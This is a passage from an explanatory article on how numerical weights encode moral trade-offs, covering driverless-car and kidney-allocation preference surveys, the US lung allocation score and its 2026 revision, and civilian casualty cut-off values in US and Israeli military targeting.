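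The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each attribute after a session, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment. The most common setting for age was not equal treatment, and people still clearly favoured saving the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved that particular slider.

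The two teams therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Most people want the car to ignore gender, fitness and status when a survey gives them that option. The dispute is about age, where the answer seems to depend on how the researchers ask. The voting rule learned only from forced choices, so it can include weights on gender and profession that many of its own voters would have rejected if asked.

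Engineers can easily remove those weights, but then they are overruling the survey. They have already done so in part by deciding what to ask. The Moral Machine doesn't vary race, and Bigman and Gray suggest that a forced choice between black and white people might well reveal a bias that nobody wants in a car. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving race out is itself an ethical choice that the data can't justify. Freedman and colleagues partly answer this by letting respondents propose the attributes and dropping any that more people opposed than supported, but they still chose to limit the number to three.

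### Different answers on another day

All of these surveys assume that a person's answers don't change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants 60 questions about kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

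In the larger of the two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer to the three easy repeated questions at least 99% of the time. The other three repeated questions were controversial. In one, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants split 53% to 47%, and the average participant gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time.

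These figures make people look slightly more consistent than they are. Someone who saw a question 20 times and answered by tossing a coin would still give their more common answer about 59% of the time. Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain why answers varied. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Their answers were less stable on questions they found difficult.

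Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of this noise cancels out when a system averages many voters. Boerstler and colleagues don't refute this, because they measured individuals rather than the average. But averaging doesn't remove all the effects of noise. Suppose 60% of people favour patient A and 40% favour patient B, and each person gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. About 57% of the answers will then favour A. A keeps the majority, but under the formula from the kidney study, the ratio of A's score to B's falls from 1.5 to 1.34. Random changes of mind therefore do little harm to a system that uses only the order of the scores, but more to one that uses their size.

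The changes may not all be random. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found significant differences between the models' predictions, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided. Longer surveys would help detect this, but they tire people. One alternative is active learning, in which software picks each new question based on earlier answers and so needs to ask fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers must first check how much people's answers are likely to vary and whether the model's assumptions about their preferences are sound.

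### Weights for six attributes

A more recent study, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), covered fewer character types and more kinds of harm. Its 89 participants, recruited on a Dutch university campus and mostly students, each answered 24 questions about what a driverless car should do. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, whether the car broke the law, and damage to the environment.

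The resulting model has two stages. If one option threatens death or serious injury and the other threatens at most a minor injury, the car chooses the second. This strict priority is based on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. If both options threaten death or serious injury, or neither does, the model adds up weights for all six attributes.

Death and serious injury are on the same side of the line, so the weights decide between them, with odd results. In the first version of the model for severe cases, a serious injury scored 0.455 and a death −0.697. A severe traffic violation by the car scored −1.87, and driving legally scored 0. If everything else is equal:

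- seriously injuring someone while breaking the law scores 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.415
- killing someone while driving legally scores −0.697 + 0 = −0.697

The car would kill the person, which the participants probably did not want. Every participant said that a car should always consider physical harm, and only 13% said the same of legality. The survey combined many attributes at once, and 13 pairs of the model's weights were so closely correlated that the data could barely separate them. Gros and colleagues later removed or merged some of the weights for this reason. An engineer who used the original weights unchanged would have built a car that made a trade-off probably none of the participants would defend.

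The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between two actions that were not used to fit them, where guessing would get 50%. Gros and colleagues consider this a reasonable start for such simple models, and it shows that the attributes influenced people's choices. But the models got more than a third of the choices wrong, even for a fairly uniform group of students.

This is partly because the students disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers often require. Gros and colleagues propose to keep updating the weights with feedback from the public, and to try models whose weights vary by respondent. Such models would probably predict individual answers better, but a car choosing between two actions can use only one set of weights.

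## The score that ranks patients for donor lungs in the United States

A score based partly on a survey has ranked patients waiting for donor lungs in the United States since March 2023, whereas Freedman and colleagues tested their kidney scores only in simulations.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national waiting list under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). When lungs become available, a computer scores every compatible patient out of 100 and ranks them from highest to lowest. The organisation that recovers the lungs must offer them in that order, and each patient's transplant team can accept or decline.

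### How the points add up

The score is a weighted sum of ratings, one for each attribute. Each attribute has its own scale, which turns the patient's details into a rating between 0 and 1.

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the original weights for OPTN's board. They add up to 100.

| Attribute | Weight | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | People likely to die soonest |
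| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | People likely to live longest |
| Blood type | 5 | People who match few donors |
| Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | People who match few donors |
| Height | 5 | People who match few donors |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | All or nothing |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | All or nothing |
| Cost of travel | 5 | People listed near the donor |
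| Other effects of distance, such as time and the risk of mishaps | 5 | People listed near the donor |

The urgency scale is a steep curve:

rating = (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

Here "days" means the patient's expected survival over the next year without a transplant. A patient whose expected survival falls from 365 days to 335 gains 0.3 points, while one who falls from 30 days to none gains about 6. The Lung Transplantation Committee, which designed the score, reasoned that a day's wait uses up a quarter of the remaining chance of someone with four days left, but only 1% for someone with 100 days left.

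Each extra year of expected life within the first five years after a transplant earns a patient 5 points. Being under 18 earns 20 points, as much as four extra years, and having donated an organ earns 5 points, as much as one extra year.

Adults get no points for age itself, but both survival estimates take age into account. If the formula gives a patient too low a score, their medical team can ask a review board for more points on any factor except distance.

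### The weights implied by the old rules

Before 2023, the computer sorted patients into 36 ordered groups by distance, age and blood type. It compared their medical need only within each group, using a lung allocation score that combined urgency with expected survival. Distance did not affect the order of patients within the same distance zone, but patients listed within 250 nautical miles (about 288 ordinary miles) of the donor's hospital came before those farther away. Someone 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90, and probably close to death, therefore ranked below someone 249 nautical miles away with a score of 30.

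Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated the weights that these rules implied. They took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018 and fitted the formula that best reproduced the order:

priority = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance + terms for age and blood type

The formula's rankings were close to the real rankings, with an average correlation of 0.93. In the formula, 25 points of medical need count as much as 143 miles of distance, since each changes the total by 1. Stewart and colleagues caution that such trade-offs don't necessarily reflect what policy makers intended.

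Each attribute's percentage was its share of the total difference in priority between the best and worst values in the data. Distance ran from 0 to 4,415 miles, which made a difference of 30.9 to a patient's priority. Medical need made a difference of 3.8, blood type 2.0 and age 1.6, so distance accounted for 81% of the total.

That percentage depends heavily on the farthest patient on the lists. With D as the longest distance included, the weight on distance is:

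0.007 × D / (0.007 × D + 7.47)

It falls to 48% if the longest distance is 1,000 miles, 32% at 500 and 19% at 250. The rule is the same in each case, with 25 points of medical need worth 143 miles. In a footnote to *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) acknowledges that 4,415 miles may be infeasible but adds that distance was still the most important factor over shorter ranges. On the published coefficients, this is true only if the range extends beyond about 550 miles.

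### Comparing priorities in pairs

In the summer of 2020, OPTN asked patients, professionals and the public what the weights should be. Using the analytic hierarchy process, participants compared priorities two at a time. They chose the more important one and rated how much more important it was, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely).

The method treats these ratings as ratios. Suppose someone rates urgency as 2 times as important as survival after a transplant, survival as 3 times as important as distance, and urgency as 6 times as important as distance. The weights are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. Most people's answers aren't this consistent, so the method uses the weights that fit them best.

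The exercise had 196 participants, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, their relatives or others close to them. The committee's members also did the exercise. The table compares the results with the old rules and with the score that OPTN adopted.

| Priority | Implied by old rules | 2020 participants | Committee members | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
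| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biology that limits matches | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The participants' figures give six groups of people equal influence. The committee's published figures add up to 91%, so at least one may be a misprint. The 4% for age in the old rules put adults ahead of children under 12 for adult donors' lungs, while the later figures all favour people under 18.

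The groups disagreed about which factor should count most. Only professionals at transplant hospitals ranked urgency highest. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked priority for previous donors highest, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. These staff, who arrange the journeys, also gave distance more weight than any other group.

Participants also divided 100% between urgency and survival in the first year after a transplant. The general public gave urgency 36%, and hospital professionals gave it 56%. Its weight in the existing lung allocation score was 67%. Among both patients and hospital professionals, some people gave extreme ratings in favour of urgency and others gave extreme ratings against it. These answers averaged out to a mild preference that may not describe many participants.

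Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion poll. Before he gave the six groups equal influence, the results leaned towards the views of hospital professionals, who took part in the largest numbers. Another weakness is that participants compared broad priorities, such as medical urgency and efficient placement, rather than fixed amounts of each. Someone who ranked urgency above distance might have been picturing a journey of 50 miles or one of 4,000.

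### Choosing the final weights

The committee used the exercise as a starting point and then looked at simulations of what different weights would do. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, produced these results for scores that weighted urgency and survival equally:

| | Old rules | 10% on distance | 15% on distance | 20% on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
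| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient (miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs expected to fly | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

All three scores prevented many deaths compared with the old rules. The committee chose a 10% weight on distance, as the participants had. Raising it to 15% would have cut the median distance by 70 miles but added nine simulated deaths. An increase of nine could be an artefact of the model, but deaths also rose with the weight on distance when urgency counted twice as much as survival.

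Giving urgency twice the weight of survival would have reduced deaths on the waiting list further, to 231 when distance had 10% of the weight. But slightly more recipients would have died within two years of their transplant, 23.7% compared with 23.4%. Miller and Alcorn report that giving urgency and survival equal weights of 25% produced the best combined survival. They also say the community wanted about a quarter on each, more than the 18% and 19% in Alcorn's table.

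Some participants had complained that one year was too short a period for judging a transplant, so the committee extended it to five. This changed what the weight meant, because 25 points spread over five years gives 0.014 points for each extra expected day of life, instead of the 0.07 it would give over one year. The participants had compared priorities using the one-year measure.

Researchers at MIT ran an optimisation and found that transplant rates for children improved little once the weight on being under 18 passed 20%. The law requires OPTN to address children's particular needs. In its ethical guidance, OPTN also appeals to the "fair innings" principle that everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan.

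One example in HRSA's guide to the score compares a ten-year-old with a 69-year-old who once donated an organ. At the slightly lower weights in force since May 2026, the child scores 59.3 and the older patient scores 40.7. Without the points for being under 18, the child would score 40.4 and rank second.

The points depend on age at listing, so a patient listed the day before their 18th birthday gets all 20, while one listed the day after gets none. The committee considered tapering the points off with age but lacked the data to choose a time frame. It also worried that late referrals might reflect unequal access to care, and it left patients referred late to apply to the review board.

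The committee gave previous donors 5% of the weight, about half of what participants wanted. It argued that previous donors very rarely need a lung transplant, and that giving them more weight would mean taking it from something else. This argument is weak because if the other weights all fell in proportion, patients who had never donated would stay in the same order. The only patients to lose a place would be the few whom a previous donor overtook.

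OPTN then published the proposal and received 237 comments. Fewer than 1% of respondents opposed it, and the committee left the weights unchanged. Some respondents wanted less weight on survival after a transplant because it is harder to predict than survival on the waiting list. Others suspected that distance needed more weight because the score might not account for some logistical difficulties.

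### The correction for blood type O

As with kidneys, patients with blood type O depend on type O donors. About half of lung donors are type O, but patients of every other blood type can take their lungs too. Soon after the score came into use, transplant rates for type O patients fell unexpectedly. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions, attributes the fall to dropping the old rules' preference for patients with the same blood type as the donor. Sinha says the simulations had underestimated the effect of this change.

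The rating scale probably made this worse. For antibodies and height, the score uses the curve

rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

where p is the share of donors a patient can't match. The curve stays low until p is close to 1. A patient who can't match half of donors gets a rating of 0.09, or 0.45 points out of 5. The 2021 proposal described a steep curve for blood type as well. If it was the same curve, type O patients got less than half a point from an attribute with a weight of 5%, because no blood type came near the top of the scale.

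In September 2023 OPTN widened the blood type scale so that type O patients get the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The weight on blood type stayed at 5%. Sinha says that transplant rates for type O improved afterwards. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) criticised OPTN for allowing only 14 days for comments on the correction.

### The emergency action of November 2025

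The organisations that recover lungs sometimes give them to someone lower on the list without offering them to everyone above, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), HRSA reported in October 2025 that this had become more common, and that the rise correlated with the introduction of the new score.

The score might plausibly have contributed to out-of-sequence allocation because it can put patients from many distant hospitals near the top of a list. An organisation may then have to deal with many transplant teams in the short time that the lungs remain usable. ISHLT (2024) had already noted longer journeys and more offers before a team accepted. But a correlation doesn't show that the score was the cause, and the committee said that out-of-sequence allocation had many causes.

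At the end of October, the committee opposed any change to the score that was expected to increase deaths on the waiting list, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025). It preferred to strengthen monitoring and speed up the introduction of efficiency measures that OPTN had already approved. The board nevertheless asked for a proposal by 20 November.

According to the summary of that day's board meeting (OPTN, 2025), out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards the level it had been at before the new score. The committee unanimously expressed "discomfort" with changing the score then. It voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that if the board insisted on acting, the most responsible option was to raise the weight on distance to 15% and adopt a new distance scale. The board approved both changes by 30 votes to 2. Its members had discussed whether the fall would last once people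 no longer felt watched, which is a fair reason not to rely on it.

The short deadline limited the simulations, but they showed that deaths on the waiting list rose when the weight on distance exceeded 15%. The chosen combination avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, but short patients remained particularly sensitive to the change.

The revised score took effect on 7 May 2026. It replaces the two distance scales with one worth 15 points and multiplies every other weight by 85/90. The weights for urgency and survival fall from 25 to 23.61 each, the weight for being under 18 falls from 20 to 18.89, and the weights for the smaller attributes fall from 5 to 4.72 each.

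### How the change reorders two patients

Suppose that a woman listed 500 miles from the donor leads a man listed 50 miles away by 3 points on everything except distance. The published formulas give them these points for distance:

| | Man, 50 miles | Woman, 500 miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 score, cost of travel | 4.92 | 4.23 | 0.69 |
| 2023 score, other effects of distance | 4.92 | 4.04 | 0.87 |
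| 2023 score, total | 9.83 | 8.27 | 1.56 |
| 2026 score, single scale | 14.70 | 11.25 | 3.45 |

Under the 2023 score, distance takes 1.56 points off her 3-point lead on everything else, so she ranks first by 1.44 points. Under the 2026 score, that 3-point lead shrinks to 3 × 85/90, or 2.83 points, and she loses 3.45 points for distance, so she ranks second, 0.62 points behind.

Their order reversed because of the new distance scale, and the higher weight alone would not have been enough. If OPTN had kept the old scales and multiplied their points by 1.5, she would have lost 2.34 points for distance and still ranked first. The new scale is almost flat between 100 and 400 miles, then falls steeply until 1,000. HRSA's guide says the steep part should reduce the number of hospitals at the top of each list. The next table shows how many points a patient loses compared with someone listed at the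 donor's own hospital.

| Distance in miles | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 1.35 | 2.10 |
| 400 | 1.57 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.82 | 11.25 |

Lungs rarely travel more than 1,000 miles. In 2023, distance could change a patient's score by up to 10 points, but by at most 2.8 within that range. Most of the 10 points separated patients who were farther from the donor and unlikely to get the lungs anyway. Distance can now change the score by up to 11.25 points within 1,000 miles, so its effect in that range has roughly quadrupled, although its official weight rose by only half.

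The change also makes distance count for more relative to survival. The woman's extra 450 miles used to offset 114 days of expected survival after a transplant, and now they offset 267.

The other weights all fell by the same proportion, so patients listed at the same hospital keep their order. But each medical advantage now makes up for fewer miles. For example, if a type A patient is listed 50 miles from a type O donor, an otherwise identical type O patient used to rank higher from up to about 1,600 miles away. The limit is now about 570 miles.

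### Results and objections

Early studies of the 2023 score found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to a review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). The simulations had also predicted fewer deaths. But comparisons over time can't easily separate the score's effects from those of other changes. A transplant physician who commented anonymously on the 2026 revision points out that new technology and a growing number of donations after circulatory death have also changed lung transplantation.

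ISHLT and the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, strongly oppose the 2026 revision. ISHLT argues that the change may make access depend more on where a patient is listed, which under federal rules should matter only as far as necessary. It also worries about patients who are biologically hard to match. The foundation says the change went ahead despite the committee's unanimous opposition. The committee was unanimously opposed in general, but the foundation leaves out the committee's conditional vote for 15%.

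Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, worry about older patients with scarred lungs. These patients already lose points because they are expected to live fewer years after a transplant, and they may need lungs from farther away. The directors add that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. The filters would shorten the lists without penalising patients at hospitals willing to travel, but only if hospitals used them.

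Sinha objects to the emergency procedure, which let the board act before asking for public comment. He argues that OPTN had time to consult if it could wait almost six months to put the change into effect. He wants the old weights back. Failing that, he would take the 5 points added for distance entirely from the points given to children, because he says no adult could overtake a child who still had 15. But under the formula's original weights, an adult expected to live 30 days gets 18.9 points for urgency, enough to overtake a child with 15 points who is expected to live the whole year, if they are otherwise equal.

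OPTN plans to give the committee new figures every month and a detailed report every three months, with separate results by blood type, height, age and other characteristics. It will treat August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period because organisations were already under greater scrutiny by then. This should help to distinguish the effect of the new weights from the effect of the scrutiny. But if out-of-sequence allocation was already close to its old level by May, the revision had little room to improve it.

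The public comment period closed on 3 July 2026. The revision expires 12 months after its effective date unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. If the year runs from 7 May 2026, the board has until May 2027 to decide.

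## Civilian casualty limits in military targeting

A commander planning an airstrike has to decide how many civilian deaths the military gain can justify. Some armed forces have given their commanders a number to use in making that decision.

### The proportionality rule

The law of war bans deliberate attacks on civilians. It allows an attack on a military target even if the attacker expects some civilians to die. But Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits such an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this the rule of proportionality.

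According to *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), neither the treaty nor military manuals explain what "excessive" means. In the manuals' easy examples, bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. In harder cases, the commander has to assign a weight to the expected harm, giving less weight to unlikely harm, and compare it with the weight of the military advantage.

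Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. People can count civilian deaths, but the advantage might be a destroyed bridge, a dead general or an hour gained. The value of destroying the same target also changes with the situation. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) describes an enemy tank next to civilian homes. Destroying the tank is worth a lot if it is holding up a battalion of about 1,000 troops. It is worth less if the tank is slowly approaching a battalion in hidden defensive positions, so the same number of civilian deaths may then be excessive.

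Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, complained that the rule doesn't specify "what is the equation and what is the exchange rate". He wanted numbers so that he could instruct soldiers. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) quotes him as evidence that the law gives too little guidance.

A few official opinions come close to giving a number. In 2005 Israel's High Court said that soldiers could shoot back at a hypothetical sniper firing from his porch even if they harmed a neighbour, but could not bomb the building and harm scores of people. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor considered a NATO airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. A regional Taliban commander was at the scene, and the prosecutor thought even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. Gillard, who describes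 both opinions, finds that courts have given little useful guidance on how much civilian harm is too much.

### A limit on who may approve a strike

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the maximum number of civilian deaths that a commander may accept without asking someone more senior. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, American commanders had to appeal to a higher headquarters, the defence secretary or even the president if a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off value.

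The cut-off value doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful. If a commander's limit is 10, a strike expected to kill 8 civilians and destroy one supply truck is under the limit but may well be excessive. Destroying a missile launcher aimed at a city may be lawful even if the strike is expected to kill 12 civilians. Governments also set limits for political reasons. NATO allowed no expected civilian deaths in its 2011 air campaign in Libya, which is much stricter than the law requires.

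In practice, officers may treat the two questions as one. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that a strike below the cut-off value may go ahead without further checks that it is lawful. The law requires a separate judgement about every attack, and a fixed number makes that judgement easy to skip.

Applying the cut-off value also requires an estimate of how many people will die. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a house is empty and a 50% chance that a family of 12 is at home, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The expected number of deaths is 6, but the worst case is 12. If the limit is 10, the commander can approve the strike alone based on the expected number, but not based on the worst case.

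American planners make these estimates using a classified method called collateral damage estimation. Analysts study the pattern of daily life around the target and use software to compare the effects of different weapons. The results depend on the population data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that planners used historical census figures, which he was sure were very old.

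A casualty estimate can be badly wrong even when the target is clear. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The Pentagon said the strike was lawful, since the rule concerns the harm an attacker expects.

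### The American limit from 2001 to 2018

Before 2001, American commanders judged proportionality without a set number. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, told Defense Daily that this changed because of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. Gersten, who headed the cell that operated the Predator drones, recalls that a drone found Omar leaving his house with four other people. Gersten thought they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said that nobody could prove it and told the general in charge not to fire, and Omar drove away.

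A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. According to Gersten, the purpose was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could go ahead. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests the limit began as a way to permit strikes, though people later defended it as a restraint.

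The limit was 30 civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2011 the US military was calling this limit the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". The value was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The value also varied with the target. Gersten says it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

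Under a limit of zero, commanders could still seek approval for strikes that put civilians at risk. In the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of about 15. He says that Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If superiors never refuse, commanders can exceed the limit just by calling. Having to call may still have deterred commanders from proposing some strikes, because they would have had to justify them to a general in the middle of the night.

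The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said that the military hadn't found them "effective or useful".

### Whether the limits protected civilians

Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, thought commanders needed a cut-off value or something like it to make them discuss civilian deaths before a campaign. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, similarly argued that air crews and planners need a check because they are far from the ground and have little contact with the people they endanger. He told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilian harm falls when the limit is low, such as 1 or 5.

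Some officers thought the limit did more harm than good. Gersten said that no number set in advance can allow for the confusion and speed of combat. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that the zero limit slowed the campaign against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He also defended the law's tolerance of some civilian deaths, because a complete ban would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Deptula's argument about delay could be correct, but it depends on whether the enemy kills more civilians in the extra time than the stricter limit spares, and he gave no figures for either.

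Critics also complained that the military rarely checked predicted deaths against actual ones. Garlasco said that ground investigations in Afghanistan had stopped in 2015, and that without them nobody could know whether the models were accurate. If a model consistently predicts half the deaths that strikes cause, a limit of 10 predicted deaths allows strikes that kill 20. The models might also have predicted too many deaths in some cases, so that commanders used less force than they could have.

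Howard replied that so many factors affect civilian deaths that statistics on any one estimation tool would be impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying such statistics were practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

Garlasco saw the unreliable estimates as a reason to think the cut-off value served little purpose. But even without a cut-off, a commander needs a rough estimate of how many people will die to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Woods, by contrast, worried more about losing the cut-off because he didn't trust the estimates.

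### Israel's limits and the Lavender system

The best-known recent limits are Israeli. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a system of the same name that helped the Israeli military identify targets in Gaza. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

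Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender had marked, according to a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces. They said it had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants, and that on several occasions it approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. The NZ Herald reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, put the figure for a high-level militant in the 2014 war at one civilian.

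Lavender's score and the casualty limit interact. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, the system is said to give people a score from 1 to 100, with an adjustable threshold for treating someone as a militant. Suppose that a strike kills the marked person and 20 civilians:

| Share of marked people who are militants | Expected militants killed | Expected civilians killed | Civilians per militant |
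|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 20.1 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20.5 | 41 |

Lowering the score threshold would mark more people as targets with less certainty, so the number of civilians killed for each actual militant could double even if the official limit stayed at 20. The calculation also assumes that the target is at home. One soldier has described a strike on an apartment that killed the owner's two daughters after he had gone out and left his phone behind.

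In December 2024 The New York Times reported similar limits, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the main finding, that immediately after the attack of 7 October the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to Nukta, the newspaper said the military sometimes assessed the risk with a "crude statistical model". The Times also found that the high command had approved a few strikes that put as many as 100 civilians at risk.

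The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians whom its strikes could endanger each day, according to Country News' account of the investigation. A daily limit addresses Huemer's objection that acts under a threshold can add up. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the same point about approving strikes one at a time. He notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. If each strike had killed 20 civilians, 300,000 people would have died. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded about 72,000 deaths by February 2026, including fighters. Most strikes must therefore have killed far fewer than 20 civilians, so a limit of 20 per strike did almost nothing to limit the total.

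### What the Israeli military accepts and denies

The Israeli military (IDF) replied in 2024 that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It said its directives require analysts to check every target independently, and that commanders assess the expected harm and military advantage of each strike instead of approving strikes by category. The Forward reported that, after the Times investigation, the IDF told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to the law.

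The documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in 2026. In it, 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing of Gaza. The title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. "Twenty NAZA" meant that up to 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for one target, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). One interviewee said that 20 became the benchmark for junior members of Hamas, and that soldiers killed them "without a second thought".

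*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the Israeli military now acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds. The military says that strikes with higher estimates of civilian casualties needed approval from more senior officers, and that whoever decided also had to judge whether the harm was excessive. By this account, the Israeli thresholds worked like the American cut-off value.

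| Claim | Who makes it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds determined who could approve a strike | Soldiers and the military | Acknowledges it |
| Mid-ranking officers could put up to 20 civilians at risk | The New York Times | Says its rules changed but it followed the law |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked | One of Abraham's sources | Says its directives require independent checks |
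| Commanders approved risking 500 civilian deaths for one target | One interviewee in *NAZA* | Denies planning or approving anything close to it |

The claim about 500 deaths has the weakest support. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* says that the film offers no evidence for it beyond one interviewee, and criticises the film-makers for not asking the military to respond before release. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who would have seen early estimates rather than final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replies that some of them took part in final authorisation. The film-makers say that they checked testimony against classified documents.

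The claims about limits of 15 or 20 are better supported, because two investigations reported them and the military accepts that thresholds existed. Still, Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns that reporting on Lavender is very limited and hard to verify. The military's reply about independent checks describes what the directives require, so it doesn't settle whether officers acted as Abraham's sources say they did.

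*The airstrikes we canceled*, by an Israeli reservist who helped to plan and request airstrikes, defends the use of casualty estimates. He calls the number "a brake" because, when it is high, planners choose a smaller bomb, change the timing, issue a warning or cancel the strike. He says that intelligence teams track each neighbourhood's population through phone signals, aerial images and responses to evacuation calls. The counts are never exact, but at times they showed fewer than 5% of the usual residents in front-line areas and about three times the usual number in a designated humanitarian zone. He compares the Israeli system to the American one, although the Pentagon dropped its cut-off values in 2018.

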